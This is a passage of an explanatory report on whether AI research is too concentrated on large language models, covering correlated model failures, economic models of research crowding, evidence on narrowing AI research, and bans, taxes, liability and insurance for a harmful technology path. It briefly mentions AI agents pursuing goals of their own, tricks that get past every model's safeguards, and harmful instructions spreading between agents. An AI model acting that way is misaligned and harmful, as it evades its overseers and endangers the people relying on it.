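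Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who use these models to choose applicants. Each of 20 firms interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If the firms' choices had been unrelated, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, because many of the models rejected the same people.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At that level, averaging the three models' forecasts is about as useful as averaging those of 1.2 independent forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, but this affects people too, so it doesn't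 explain why the models' errors are so much more alike than people's.

Better models may fail together more often. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision that simply corrected a wrong price. The more capable two models were, the more alike their remaining behaviour was, while coming from the same company made no significant difference. If this behaviour has variance σ² for one model and average correlation ρ between models, the variance of the average of N models is

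(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding models shrinks only the first term. In this experiment, the second term was 0.010 and a single model's variance was 0.021, so adding models could remove at most about half of the variance.

The similarity did no harm while the models had good information. In a simulated market, prices followed the asset's true value more closely as AI traders replaced random ones. Ross and colleagues then gave all the traders commentary that overstated the true value by 25–30%. With only AI traders in the market, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline. The commentary was a common cause, like the one in the reactor example, but it came from outside the models, so replacing one company's model with another's would not have removed it.

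Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, found shared failures in software too. They used five coding systems, running various models, to write programs in three languages to the same specification. They then ran a million test inputs through the 48 programs that passed an initial screening. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. They traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which had also caused errors by human programmers in an experiment published in 1986. Formally verified AI also depends on a written specification, so it may have the same weakness.

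Diversity still helped. When three programs voted on each answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and more than two-thirds of the possible groups of three had none. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models construct their answers by checking how well one model's text compresses alongside another's. Groups of five chosen for being different gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. These results support using several models to catch errors, as long as risk calculations don't treat the models as independent.

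Insurers worry about causes that could affect many customers at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) lists poisoned training data, tricks that get past every model's safeguards, harmful instructions that spread from agent to agent, and flaws in the protocols that nearly all agents use to connect to other software. It also notes that most application developers keep a second provider's model ready as a backup. This protects them if one provider goes offline, but not if both providers' models have the same weakness.

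Chips are another shared input. Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers use, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, so an interruption to production in Taiwan would slow nearly every path. Rival chip designs can also have the same flaw. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a security weakness in processors designed by Intel, AMD and Arm, because all three used the same technique to make them faster. Links of this kind matter for outages and break-ins, but much less for whether an AI system pursues dangerous goals.

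Nearly all of this evidence is about wrong answers from large language models, which most developers train in similar ways. It suggests that different companies' versions of the leading path are poor fallbacks for one another. Nobody can yet measure how closely the harms of agents are linked to those of a rival such as Scientist AI, because no one has used the rival at scale.

How closely the harms are linked probably depends on the kind of harm. Scientist AI would learn from much of the same text as agents, so if agents do harm by giving people false information or giving criminals useful information, Scientist AI could easily do the same. If agents do harm because they pursue goals of their own, evidence of that harm should have much less effect on the estimated chance that Scientist AI is harmful, provided its designers have succeeded in building a system without goals.

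## Whether markets put too much research into the leading path

The market may put too much research into the leading path even when a planner would favour that path. In one of Gans's examples, the planner assigned 80% of researchers to harmful technology A, while private rewards drew 88%. If markets usually overshoot, a government that wants to concentrate research on the leading path does not need to subsidise it, and supporters of diversification have an argument for public funding that holds even if no technology ever does harm.

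Economists have proposed several reasons why markets might put too much research into the leading path. Some apply more clearly to technology paths than others do, and most imply smaller losses than one might expect.

### Crowding into the best problem

*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) starts with two researchers and two problems. Suppose solving the better problem is worth 2 and solving the other is worth 1. A researcher working alone has a 3/8 chance of solving either problem. Two researchers working on the same problem have only a 1/2 chance of solving it, because much of their work overlaps.

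If both researchers work on the better problem, the expected value is ½ × 2 = 1. If they split up, it is 3/8 × (2 + 1) = 1.125, so a planner would split them. But both stay on the better problem, because each expects to earn half the total there, 0.5, and would expect only 0.375 from switching to the other problem. The second researcher to join the better problem adds only 0.25 to the expected value of solving it but expects to receive 0.5. The other 0.25 comes out of the first researcher's expected earnings.

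When there are many researchers, they keep switching problems until the average return per person is the same on every problem. A planner would instead equalise the marginal return, which is what the last person to join each problem adds. Patents do not correct this bias. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, crowding occurs even though whoever solves a problem receives its full value to society.

Gans applies the same reasoning to two paths and proves that crowding distorts the market's split between them only if it gets worse as a path fills up. Under the square-root rule it doesn't, because the last researcher to join a path always adds half as much as the average researcher there, however many have already joined. Private rewards therefore overstate the value of joining either path by the same factor, so the planner and the market both put 88% of the researchers on the leading path when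 neither path does harm.

The answer changes if h(s) = 2√s − s. Half the researchers then have a 91% chance of achieving the next step, and the last quarter to join raises the chance only from 98% to 100%. This rule fits Gans's assumptions better than the square root does, because he assumes that a researcher who joins a path after all the others adds nothing. If A is one step ahead and neither path does harm, the market puts 78% of the researchers on A, while the planner would put 63% there. At the market's division, the last researcher on A adds a tenth of the average for A, and the last one on B adds about a third of the average for B.

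However, this mistake leaves the country's expected total less than 1% below the planner's result. An even split would do slightly better than the market but still fall short of the planner's result.

Hopenhayn and Squintani think the losses could be far larger. In their example, when each researcher works on one problem and never moves, the best division of researchers is worth at most about 20% more than the market's. They then let researchers move to new problems at a cost, which adds two effects. Whoever solves a problem forces everyone else working on it to move, and ignores their moving costs. A planner also recognises that a good problem left unsolved this year can be solved later, whereas a researcher competing for it expects a rival to solve it first. In a rough calculation based on estimates of patent values, the market achieves only about 28% of the best possible value.

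That figure is sensitive to the model's assumptions. It falls to about 17% as the cost of moving approaches zero, but in a simpler version of the same model the bias disappears when moving is completely free. The model also assumes that a problem is gone once it is solved, so its researchers have to move to another. On a technology path such as A, a successful step opens up the next one, so researchers can stay.

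### When the winner takes everything

Competition for a single prize can also make researchers choose methods that are too similar. Suppose two teams compete for a prize of 100, which is also what a solution is worth to society. If both succeed, each has an even chance of winning. The first team uses the standard approach, which has a 40% chance of working. The second team can use the same approach, in which case the two succeed or fail together. Or it can use an unusual approach that has only a 20% chance of working, whether or not the standard one works.

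| Second team's approach | First team expects | Second team expects | Society expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Unusual | 36 | 16 | 52 |

If the second team chose the unusual approach, society would gain 12 but the team would lose 4, so it stays with the standard one. Most of the benefit would go to its rival, which would more often be the only winner.

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, prove two versions of this result, one in which an unusual project costs more and one in which it is less likely to succeed. They conclude that academics "work on projects which are far too similar". Historians of science have found many discoveries that several people made independently at about the same time, but Dasgupta and Maskin note that sensible parallel research normally produces some duplication. To show that the market produces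 too much, one would have to find more duplicates than the best portfolio would produce.

Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, studied the same kind of contest and concluded that neither firms nor society has any preference for correlation as such. In their analysis, firms may take too much or too little risk, depending on how much people dislike risk and on whether the possible discovery dates are skewed towards very early or very late ones.

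The two papers differ mainly in whether unusual projects are more expensive or less promising than standard ones. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that if unusual projects were just as cheap and promising, competing teams would choose projects as different as possible, and so would a planner. In the example, if the unusual approach's chance of success rises to 40%, the second team can expect 32 from it, compared with 20 from the standard approach. The team then switches without encouragement, as it would at any chance above 25%. The market therefore neglects only the less promising alternatives, although society would gain from adding any approach that might work when the standard one fails.

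Original research in AI is usually expensive, because software, chips and trained staff all suit the dominant designs and a team that leaves them has to do more for itself. But Dasgupta and Maskin also find that contests can push teams towards excessively risky projects, since the second-best result earns nothing. A lagging path is often the riskier choice, so this effect may bring back some of the researchers it loses because originality is expensive.

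More competitors might increase the variety of research. *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) models firms that can try various approaches to an invention, only one of which will work. All look equally promising at the start, but some cost more to try, and the cheapest attract the most firms. Letina finds that a merger reduces the variety of approaches and duplicated work, while tougher competition increases variety and reduces duplication. In many standard versions of the model, firms still try too few approaches.

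In 1998 the US Department of Justice blocked a merger between Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman that would have left the armed forces with two suppliers of aircraft and electronic systems instead of three. Letina writes that one of the department's main worries was the loss of different approaches to innovation. New AI labs could also bring more variety, but in Gan's model of competing labs, each additional lab made a catastrophe more likely.

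### Racing for quick wins

Firms may also choose a less valuable invention because they can finish it sooner. Suppose two firms could develop a drug worth 10, but only if both worked on it. Either firm could instead develop a weaker drug worth 6, alone and more quickly, and whichever drug arrives first takes the whole market. If both firms work on the better drug, each earns 5. If only one switches to the weaker drug, it earns 6 and the other earns nothing. If both switch, each earns 3. Each firm therefore earns more by switching, whatever the other does, and patients get a drug worth 6 instead of 10.

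In *The direction of innovation*, Bryan and Lemus (2017) find that firms race towards easy projects. Gans adds that researchers may give too little weight to how many later discoveries a path would make possible.

Racing doesn't always lead to too much research on the leading path. Quick wins often lie on that path, where tools, data and customers already exist, but a mature path may have few easy discoveries left while a neglected one still has many. Racing then favours the neglected path. Bryan and Lemus also find that firms sometimes choose difficult inventions because they can keep a larger share of the value.

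The bias is also hard to correct. A patent or prize rewards the invention a firm made. According to Bryan and Lemus, a policy that removes the bias has to account for the inventions the firm could have made instead, and a government will rarely know what those were.

We cannot simply add this bias to the one from crowding, either. Hopenhayn and Squintani observe that researchers in Bryan and Lemus's model can switch projects freely and never duplicate each other's work. Under these assumptions, it is best for everyone to work on the most valuable project, so crowding does no harm.

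### Improvements that others overtake

Companies may also neglect an alternative because someone else could improve on their work before anyone can sell it. Acemoglu uses this to explain why companies did so little research on electric cars while petrol cars dominated the market.

*Diversity and Technological Progress* illustrates the idea with a scientist who divides a fixed amount of time between the technology in use and an alternative that nobody can sell yet. Both technologies start with a quality of 1, and in the first of two periods the scientist may achieve one improvement on each. Before sales begin in the second period, the alternative may replace the current technology, and another scientist may improve further on the first scientist's work and take all the income from it.

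Acemoglu does not set specific values for the quantities in the model. In this example, each improvement raises quality by 50%, from 1 to 1.5 and then to 2.25. A scientist who spends a share x of their time on a technology has a √x chance of improving it. There is a 50% chance that the alternative comes into use and a 50% chance that another scientist overtakes the first.

| What a success is worth | On the current technology | On the alternative |
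|---|---|---|
| First-period sales | 1.5 | 0 |
| Second-period sales, if it is in use and nobody has overtaken it (25%) | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| **Total for the scientist** | **1.875** | **0.375** |
| Second-period value of a better version that someone else builds on it (25%) | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| **Total for society** | **2.4375** | **0.9375** |

Society gains an extra 0.5625 from a success on either technology because other people build on it, but the scientist gets none of this gain. This gap matters much more for the alternative, which is worth two and a half times as much to society as to the scientist, than for the current technology, which is worth only 30% more to society.

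Under the square-root rule, time is best divided in proportion to the squares of these totals. A scientist who follows private reward spends 96% of the time on the current technology, while a planner would choose 87%. The alternative therefore has a 20% chance of advancing under the scientist's choice and 36% under the planner's. This is a large difference for anyone who wants a fallback, but the scientist's choice lowers the total expected value of the research by only about 1.4%.

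The gap widens when others are more likely to overtake the scientist. If the chance of being overtaken is 90%, the scientist spends 99.8% of the time on the current technology, because an improvement to the alternative will almost certainly be out of date before it earns anything. The planner's share for the current technology falls slightly, to 85%, because later scientists are more likely to build on whatever the first one achieves.

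In Acemoglu's full model, where improvements arrive continually, profit-seeking scientists do no work on alternatives. This is a mistake only if alternatives replace current technologies often enough. A patent system that made every later inventor pay every earlier one would remove the bias, but Acemoglu points out that it would require today's laser companies to pay royalties to Einstein. In practice, alternatives still get some research from scientists who enjoy unfashionable work, have unusual skills or expect the alternative to succeed soon, even though they aren't paid for its full value.

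Kortum (2012), in *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"*, accepts that markets neglect alternatives but questions both the remedy and the reason. In Kortum's simpler model, discoveries are easier to make on the alternative because fewer people have looked for them. If the alternative is likely enough to come into use and the planner is patient enough, the planner moves every researcher to it, while the market diversifies.

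Kortum also suspects that electric cars were slow to improve because too few people were working on batteries. In Acemoglu's model, scientists working on the alternative technology are worse off when others join them, because the newcomers may overtake their work. Kortum thinks battery researchers would instead learn from one another, so a larger group would attract still more people, up to a point.

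He calls this argument speculative, but it affects how a government should spend money on a lagging path. A small subsidy should produce some progress if Acemoglu is right, but if Kortum is right, it may produce very little until the group is large enough to sustain itself. In that case, a government that spreads its money thinly over many alternatives could get nothing from any of them.

### When one of the paths does harm

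Of these models of market bias, only Gans's includes harm. *Distorted Innovation*, a later paper by Acemoglu, also includes it and argues that external harm and differences in profit margins can systematically distort the direction of research. Gans's model can be used to compare the market with the planner under both research rules. In the table, A again starts one step ahead, and the harm from a harmful path is 1.2 times the benefit of one step.

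| Situation | Planner's share on A if h(s) = √s | Market's share | Planner's share on A if h(s) = 2√s − s | Market's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither path does harm | 88% | 88% | 63% | 78% |
| A is harmful, B has a 0.4 chance of being harmful | 91% | 88% | 63% | 78% |
| A is harmful, B has a 0.1 chance of being harmful | 35% | 88% | 47% | 78% |

Harm to outsiders doesn't affect the market's allocation, so the market's share of researchers on A is the same in every row. If B looks promising, the market puts far too many researchers on A under either crowding rule. If B is doubtful, the result depends on the rule. Under the square-root rule, the planner would put slightly more research into A than the market does. Under the other rule, the planner would still keep most researchers on A, the harmful path, but would move 15% of the workforce away from it.

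The market can also put too much research into a harmful path that has no lead. If A and B have both advanced one step and only A has proved harmful, the planner in the earlier example puts about 93% of the researchers on B. Gans shows that the market keeps dividing them equally, because both paths still pay researchers the same.

### How narrow AI research had become by 2020

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for signs of this kind of concentration in AI. They collected 1.84 million papers posted on the website arXiv by August 2020 and used the papers' categories and vocabulary to identify those on AI. They then used a program to sort the words in the abstracts into 750 topics, and discarded 193 of these as uninformative.

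They measured diversity by how evenly the papers are spread over the topics, by how different the topics are from each other, and by a combination of the two. They calculated each measure in three versions because no single definition of diversity is obviously right.

The field was growing very fast. AI accounted for a fifth of everything posted on the site in the first half of 2020, and 60% of all the AI papers dated from after 2018. On the two measures that take account of how evenly papers are spread, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and then levelled off from about 2017. Computer vision and language processing, where deep learning had been most successful, took a growing share, while symbolic methods, which represent knowledge as explicit rules and logic, took a shrinking one. (Deep learning trains many-layered networks of artificial neurons to find patterns in data, and large language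 models are built on it.)

So the evidence indicates that diversity stopped rising, and possibly began to fall, during a period of rapid growth. "Narrowing" is a strong word for that. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that measures based on shares may miss an increase in the total range of ideas. If a field grows tenfold and a minority approach falls from 10% of papers to 5%, the number of papers on that approach still grows fivefold.

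The study also compared companies with universities. Companies made up about 10% of the institutions contributing to AI papers, ten times their share in other fields. In equal-sized samples of papers published after 2015, research with company authors was less diverse on all nine versions of the measures. Companies wrote more about language, advertising, recommendation systems and the chips that run deep learning, and less about health, law and ethics.

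A comparison of individual organisations gave weaker results. Among 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers, being a company was associated with lower research diversity in most of the 18 estimates, but only five estimates were clearly different from zero. MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley were among the least diverse organisations for their size, alongside Google and Microsoft. These universities worked closely with companies, which may have influenced their research or chosen partners who already shared their interests.

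Company papers received about twice as many citations on average, and the difference remained after Klinger and colleagues allowed for topic and year. This could mean that companies steer the field or that their work was more useful. The study is descriptive and does not distinguish between these explanations.

Its data end more than two years before ChatGPT brought large language models to the public. They show how deep learning came to dominate AI research but give little information about how researchers now divide their time between language models and other forms of deep learning.

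### Money and rival laboratories since 2025

More recently, the worry has shifted from deep learning in general to large language models. Joshi (2025), a professor at the business school IMD, argues in *The world needs to hedge its AI bets* that funding and research increasingly go to these models and to the transformer, the network design most of them use. Joshi says that alternatives attract far less. These include neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, and liquid neural networks, which keep adjusting their behaviour as new information arrives.

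Joshi does not break down papers, computing power or money by approach, so the article supports a general impression that research is concentrated but does not show how much. Its largest figures are analysts' forecasts that the world would spend several trillion dollars on data centres, chips and power over the following few years, much of it for language models. This spending is a poor measure of the research portfolio, because companies will use much of the equipment to serve customers.

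Joshi also fears that the equipment will tie the industry to one design. If research moved towards systems that needed fewer chips, much of the investment would lose its value, so its owners would have a reason to resist the change. Something similar happened with light water reactors, although the tie should be looser for AI because the same chips can run many kinds of neural network, whereas a light water reactor cannot become a heavy water one. Deep learning took off on graphics chips that companies had developed for video games.

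Part of Joshi's case was that recent language models had improved only modestly for their cost. The models of 2026 have weakened that argument considerably. Fast progress is a good reason to put more researchers on a path, so some of the concentration may be a sensible response to that progress.

Investors have also funded rivals to the leading path. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li founded World Labs, which raised $230 million in 2024 to build world models, systems that learn how a physical environment looks and changes. Yann LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to start a company based on world models. Liquid AI, which grew out of research at MIT on liquid neural networks, raised $250 million in December 2024. Donors, rather than investors, are funding LawZero's work on a system that has no goals of its own.

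These sums would once have been enormous for an untested approach, but they are small beside spending on the leading path. World Labs' and Liquid AI's fundraising rounds together equal about eight days of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. Still, Acemoglu's full model predicts that profit-seeking researchers will avoid a lagging path, and these new companies are working on one. Some investors evidently expect to earn money from an alternative before others overtake it, perhaps because they expect it to come into use soon.

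Work within the leading path also varies. Companies train language models on different chips, and Google used its own processors instead of Nvidia's for Gemini 3. French and Chinese companies publish models that other researchers can modify. Some of the most successful systems combine deep learning with older methods. Klinger and colleagues point out that AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, paired it with a search through possible moves. Similarly, a language model that writes mathematical proofs can pass them to a conventional program that checks every step.

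The value of this variety depends on what could go wrong. Models that run on other processors help protect a country against a shortage of Nvidia chips, but not against AI agents pursuing goals of their own.

### What a high share can mean

Suppose a survey found that 90% of AI researchers were working on large language models. In the models above, the planner puts between 35% and 91% of research on the leading path, depending on how crowded and harmful that path is and how promising its rival looks. The share found by the survey could therefore be far too high, about right or slightly too low.

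The figure would also depend on what the survey counted. Suppose two approaches have 100 researchers each. Each researcher costs $500,000 a year, plus $10 million a year for computing power on the first approach or $500,000 on the second. The first approach gets 91% of the money but half of the researchers. Someone worried about missing ideas should probably count researchers, while someone worried about how quickly the second approach could catch up should count money as well.

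Definitions can change the result just as much. A system that combines a language model with a proof checker could count as a language model, as neurosymbolic AI or as formal verification. Liquid AI now sells language models, so its funding could be counted under either the leading path or the alternatives. Counting publications is no more reliable, because companies do not publish everything they learn.

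Whether the market has put too much research into the leading path depends on what one more researcher would add on each path. A public funder could get some evidence by taking applications of similar quality from both paths, choosing the winners by lottery, and comparing what winners and losers had achieved a few years later. If a grant made much more difference on the lagging path, the leading one would probably be too crowded. This comparison would measure only benefits, so the funder would still have to estimate harm separately.

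The hardest part would be deciding how long to wait before comparing results. Researchers had worked out many of deep learning's main ideas by the 1980s, but the chips and data to make full use of them arrived only in the 2010s. A funder who compared results after five or ten years would probably have concluded that neural networks were getting too much money.

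## Whether to ban a harmful path or make its users pay for the harm

A government can change where researchers work without funding any research itself, because a ban or a tax on using a technology also affects what people can earn by improving it. Gans compares four rules that a government could apply once path A has proved harmful:

- A research ban stops work on A, but people may go on using the version that exists.
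- An adoption ban stops people from using any version of A.
- A tax charges A's users for the full harm they do. The government does not tax B unless B has proved harmful too.
- Liability lets people use either path, and makes users and developers pay afterwards for any harm that occurs.

Gans ranks them in this order, from worst to best. The table applies them to the case where A has advanced one step and proved harmful, while B has not advanced. One step is worth 1, the harm is 1.2 and h(s) = √s. The table also includes the market without any rule and the planner for comparison.

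| Rule | Share on A if B has a 0.4 chance of being harmful | Expected total | Share on A if B has a 0.1 chance | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research ban | 0% | 0.120 | 0% | 0.255 |
| Adoption ban | 0% | 0.260 | 0% | 0.440 |
| Tax on A only | 20% | 0.342 | 20% | 0.488 |
| No rule | 88% | 0.407 | 88% | 0.441 |
| Liability | 84% | 0.413 | 32% | 0.491 |
| Planner's choice | 91% | 0.414 | 35% | 0.491 |

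(The liability figures subtract the expected payment from B's value, as Gans's reasoning requires. The working paper's formulas add it.)

Both bans move every researcher to B. The research ban is worse because it leaves a one-step A on the market, and half the economy keeps using it even though it does more harm than good.

The tax also stops people from using A after one step, since they would gain 1 and pay 1.2. But if A advances again, they gain 2 and still pay 1.2, so A becomes worth using and some researchers keep working on it. This matters most when both paths have advanced one step and both have proved harmful. An adoption ban then leaves the country with nothing, and a research ban leaves it using two harmful technologies, for a total of −0.15. With a tax on both, researchers split evenly between the paths and the expected total is 0.47.

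Liability does better than the tax because it also covers harm from B that nobody has discovered yet.

Gans doesn't rank having no rule. In this example, having no rule beats both bans and the tax when B is doubtful, because the market already puts most researchers on A, and A usually gets its second step. This result depends on research being likely to succeed. If even a full effort fails half the time, the economy more often gets stuck with a one-step A, and the tax gives an expected total of 0.20, compared with 0.16 for no rule.

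An adoption ban lowers the expected total much less when a good fallback exists. In the earlier case where both paths had advanced one step and only A had proved harmful, the planner put 93% of the researchers on B even without a ban. Banning A in that case reduces the total by only about 2%, so a country that has already developed B loses little by being strict about A.

Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, warn that overly strong regulation discourages investment and experimentation in general. Gans's model leaves out this effect because the number of researchers is fixed, so a ban can only move them to other research paths.

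### Why a tax on A alone sends too many researchers to B

An untested one-step B brings its users a benefit of 1. If it has a 0.4 chance of doing a harm of 1.2, it is worth only 0.52 to the country on average. When the government taxes A alone, B's users and developers have no reason to take the possible harm into account. The market then puts only 20% of researchers on A, the share the planner would choose if B were certain to be harmless.

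One remedy is to tax each path by its expected harm, which is 1.2 for A and 0.48 for B. Gans proves that this achieves the planner's result whenever h(s) has the form sᵃ. He sets it aside because it might be practically or politically difficult to tax a technology before anyone has used it or seen the harm. Under liability, officials don't have to estimate B's chance of being harmful, because its users and developers will have to pay if the harm occurs and so make the estimate themselves.

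### How high a tax on A alone should be

If the government can tax only A, it should charge less than the full harm, to make up for the missing tax on B. The right amount depends on how far each path has advanced. Suppose both have advanced twice, and B has shown no harm so far. With a tax of τ, firms compare 2Δ − τ for A with 2Δ for B, while the planner compares 2Δ − δ with 2Δ − μ̃δ. The right firms use A when the two ratios are equal:

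(2Δ − τ) / 2Δ = (2Δ − δ) / (2Δ − μ̃δ), which gives τ = 2Δδ(1 − μ̃) / (2Δ − μ̃δ).

With the reactor numbers (Δ = 10, δ = 15 and μ̃ = 0.25), the tax is 13.8, a little below the harm. The January 2025 working paper has a different formula, Δδ(1 − 3μ̃) / (Δ − μ̃δ), which gives a tax of 6. At that rate 41% of sectors would use A, but the best share under the paper's own rule is 24%.

If A has advanced twice and B, which is unused, has advanced only once, the same method gives a tax of Δδ(1 − 2μ) / (Δ − μδ), and the paper's formula is correct in this case. At μ = 0.4 the tax is 7.5, which is half the harm.

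Gans also argues that if B is doubtful enough, the government should subsidise the harmful path instead of taxing it. This doesn't follow under the model's assumption that μ is at most ½. The first formula gives a positive tax whenever μ̃ is below 1, and the second gives a positive tax whenever μ is below ½ and zero at exactly ½. The paper's condition for a subsidy in the second case is μ > (δ − Δ)/δ, which is ⅓ for the reactors, yet the correct tax at μ = 0.4 is still 7.5. Above that threshold A is worth more than B, so it should have most of the users, but without a tax firms would use A in 67% of sectors, more than the 56% the planner wants. A subsidy becomes the right policy only if an untested B is more likely than not to be harmful.

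In the example from the table, the corrected tax still puts too few researchers on A, although Gans says that setting the tax this way, after the research results are in, would also divide researchers correctly if h(s) = sᵃ. If B alone advances, its developers earn 0.5, but B is worth only 0.26 to the country. If researchers foresaw these taxes, 71% of them would work on A. That is much closer to the planner's 91% than the 20% under a full tax, but liability comes closer still.

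### Companies that cannot pay

Liability works only if the people responsible can afford to pay. Gans assumes that they can pay no more than the technology earns, so they pay only 1 when a one-step B does a harm of 1.2. This limit makes little difference when the harm is so mild, but it matters far more when the harm is large. In reactor units, with Δ = 10 and μ = 0.4, an untested one-step B looks worth 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 6 to those who would be liable, however far the harm exceeds 10. Its true average worth is 5.2 if the harm is 12, 1.2 if the harm is 22, and −30 if the harm is 100, in which case liability would let people adopt a technology that the country should never have tried.

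Gans accepts that harms above 2Δ strengthen the case for bans, because banning a harmful A then loses nothing. But a ban on technologies already known to be harmful does not protect against an untested B. For very large harms, the government would have to control B before anyone relied on it.

Gans's limit is also generous, because users and developers both pay. If courts hold only one of them liable, less money is available, and the user is often the worse choice. *Principles for Product Liability With Application to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that when customers can use a product to do far more damage than they could pay for, the seller should be responsible for most of the damage. The post's main example is guns, but the argument applies equally to a criminal who uses an AI system in a large cyberattack.

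AI developers have more money than most criminals, but not enough to pay for the worst harm they could cause. Suppose a company with $20 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, but the company expects to pay only $200 million because it can't pay more than its assets. A safety measure that halved the risk for $300 million a year would reduce the expected damage by $2.5 billion a year but the company's expected payments by only $100 million, so a company that cared only about profit would not adopt it.

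### Promises a government may not keep

An adoption ban changes research only if researchers believe it will last. In the reactor example, A is worth 5 once it has advanced twice, so a government that had banned it would be tempted to lift the ban. Researchers who expected this would keep working on A. Gans assumes that the government keeps its word. In his model, though, a ban that people expect to end might do less damage than a permanent one, because the ban does harm mainly by moving everyone to B.

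The opposite problem can arise if harm grows with quality but always stays below the benefit. The government may then want to announce that it will stop using A if it proves harmful, to encourage research on B, but when the time comes it will prefer to keep using A. Liability also depends on a promise, in this case not to rescue companies after a disaster, because a company that expects a rescue is deterred much less by the threat of having to pay.

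### When developers think their product is safe

In Gans's model, everyone agrees on the chance of harm. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study the case where an AI developer is more optimistic than the rest of society. They find that liability gives the best result if the two sides agree and the developer can pay in full, but fails if they disagree.

Suppose an AI service would bring a benefit of 10 but might also cause harm of 30. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 0.4, which makes the expected harm 12. The developer puts the chance at 0.1 and expects to pay 3, so it releases the service, even though it would have to pay the full 30 if harm occurred.

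A tax of 12, charged in advance, would prevent the release, but it would not determine how many people should try the service first. In the model, a trial can reveal whether the service is harmful, and a larger trial is more likely to do so but exposes more people. An optimistic developer expects the trial to show that the service is harmless and the launch to be profitable, so it wants a larger trial than is best for society. The regulator could adjust the tax if it knew how optimistic the developer was, but developers would pretend to be pessimistic to lower their tax.

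For example, suppose the chance of learning about harm is the square root of the share of the population in the trial. The best trial size then depends on the ratio of the value of the information to the cost of exposure, and doubling this ratio makes the best trial four times as large. If the regulator puts the ratio at 0.4, the trial should include 4% of the population, which gives a 20% chance of learning about harm. A developer that puts the ratio at 0.8 would include 16%.

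Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that the regulator limit the size of the trial and then use the results to decide whether to approve a general release. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, and the policy still works if the developer couldn't pay for the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues mention a voluntary version from April 2026, when Anthropic gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about the model's risks before a wider release.

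Their conclusion depends on judging every outcome by society's beliefs. If the developer is right about the 0.1, the regulator is holding back a service worth 7 on average. The model also has only one developer and no rival path. With a rival path, trials before approval would probably favour an untested B, since Gans's planner puts more research into B when the country can test it first.

Guerreiro and colleagues add that courts may struggle to measure some harms, such as political polarisation, or trace them to a particular system. If the owner of a harmful one-step reactor had to pay for only half of its harm of 15, the owner would still make a profit of 2.5 and keep the reactor running.

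### What the law makes companies pay for

Guerreiro and colleagues describe the United States as relying mainly on liability, and the European Union as doing more before release by banning some uses of AI and supervising trials of others. The two approaches overlap, since the White House Accord provides for outside audits of American companies and the EU has been extending its liability law.

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product. People injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation without proving that its developer was careless. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier for victims to prove that an AI system had caused their loss.

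American liability law is mostly state law. Victims generally have to show that a company was negligent or sold a defective product, and it is not settled when an AI system counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of a teenage user.

Neither system is as strict as liability in Gans's model, where the people responsible pay whenever harm occurs. Negligence law excuses a developer that took reasonable care. The EU directive generally excuses a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states can limit this defence. But an untested path is doubtful because it may do harm that nobody has discovered yet. If the law excuses that harm, liability works more like the tax on A alone, and too many researchers move to B.

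### Whether insurers can make liability work

Compulsory insurance could partly solve the problem of companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause. If the company with $20 billion in assets had to buy $100 billion of cover, a fair premium would be $1 billion a year. The safety measure that halves the risk would save it $500 million in premiums, so the company would have reason to spend $300 million on it. This works only if the insurer can tell that the risk has fallen. Otherwise the company pays the same premium whatever it does and has less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard.

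*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm despite moral hazard. Insurers can inspect a company, charge it more if it takes risks, refuse cover until it improves, or pay for safety research. But they have also underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged companies to comply superficially. Trout finds the most room for improvement in catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than a company's customers, because customers punish a company for products that fail them but nobody in the market punishes it for harming outsiders.

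Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, thinks insurance could make the leading AI developers more careful, but only if the government acts. Trout proposes a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes. Ideally, a few major developers would jointly own one specialised insurer that covers them all. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer it owned alone, because it would still bear the loss itself. Shared ownership would give each developer a reason to care about the others' safety. The main difficulty is setting the price, because an insurer has no record of past AI catastrophes to work from.

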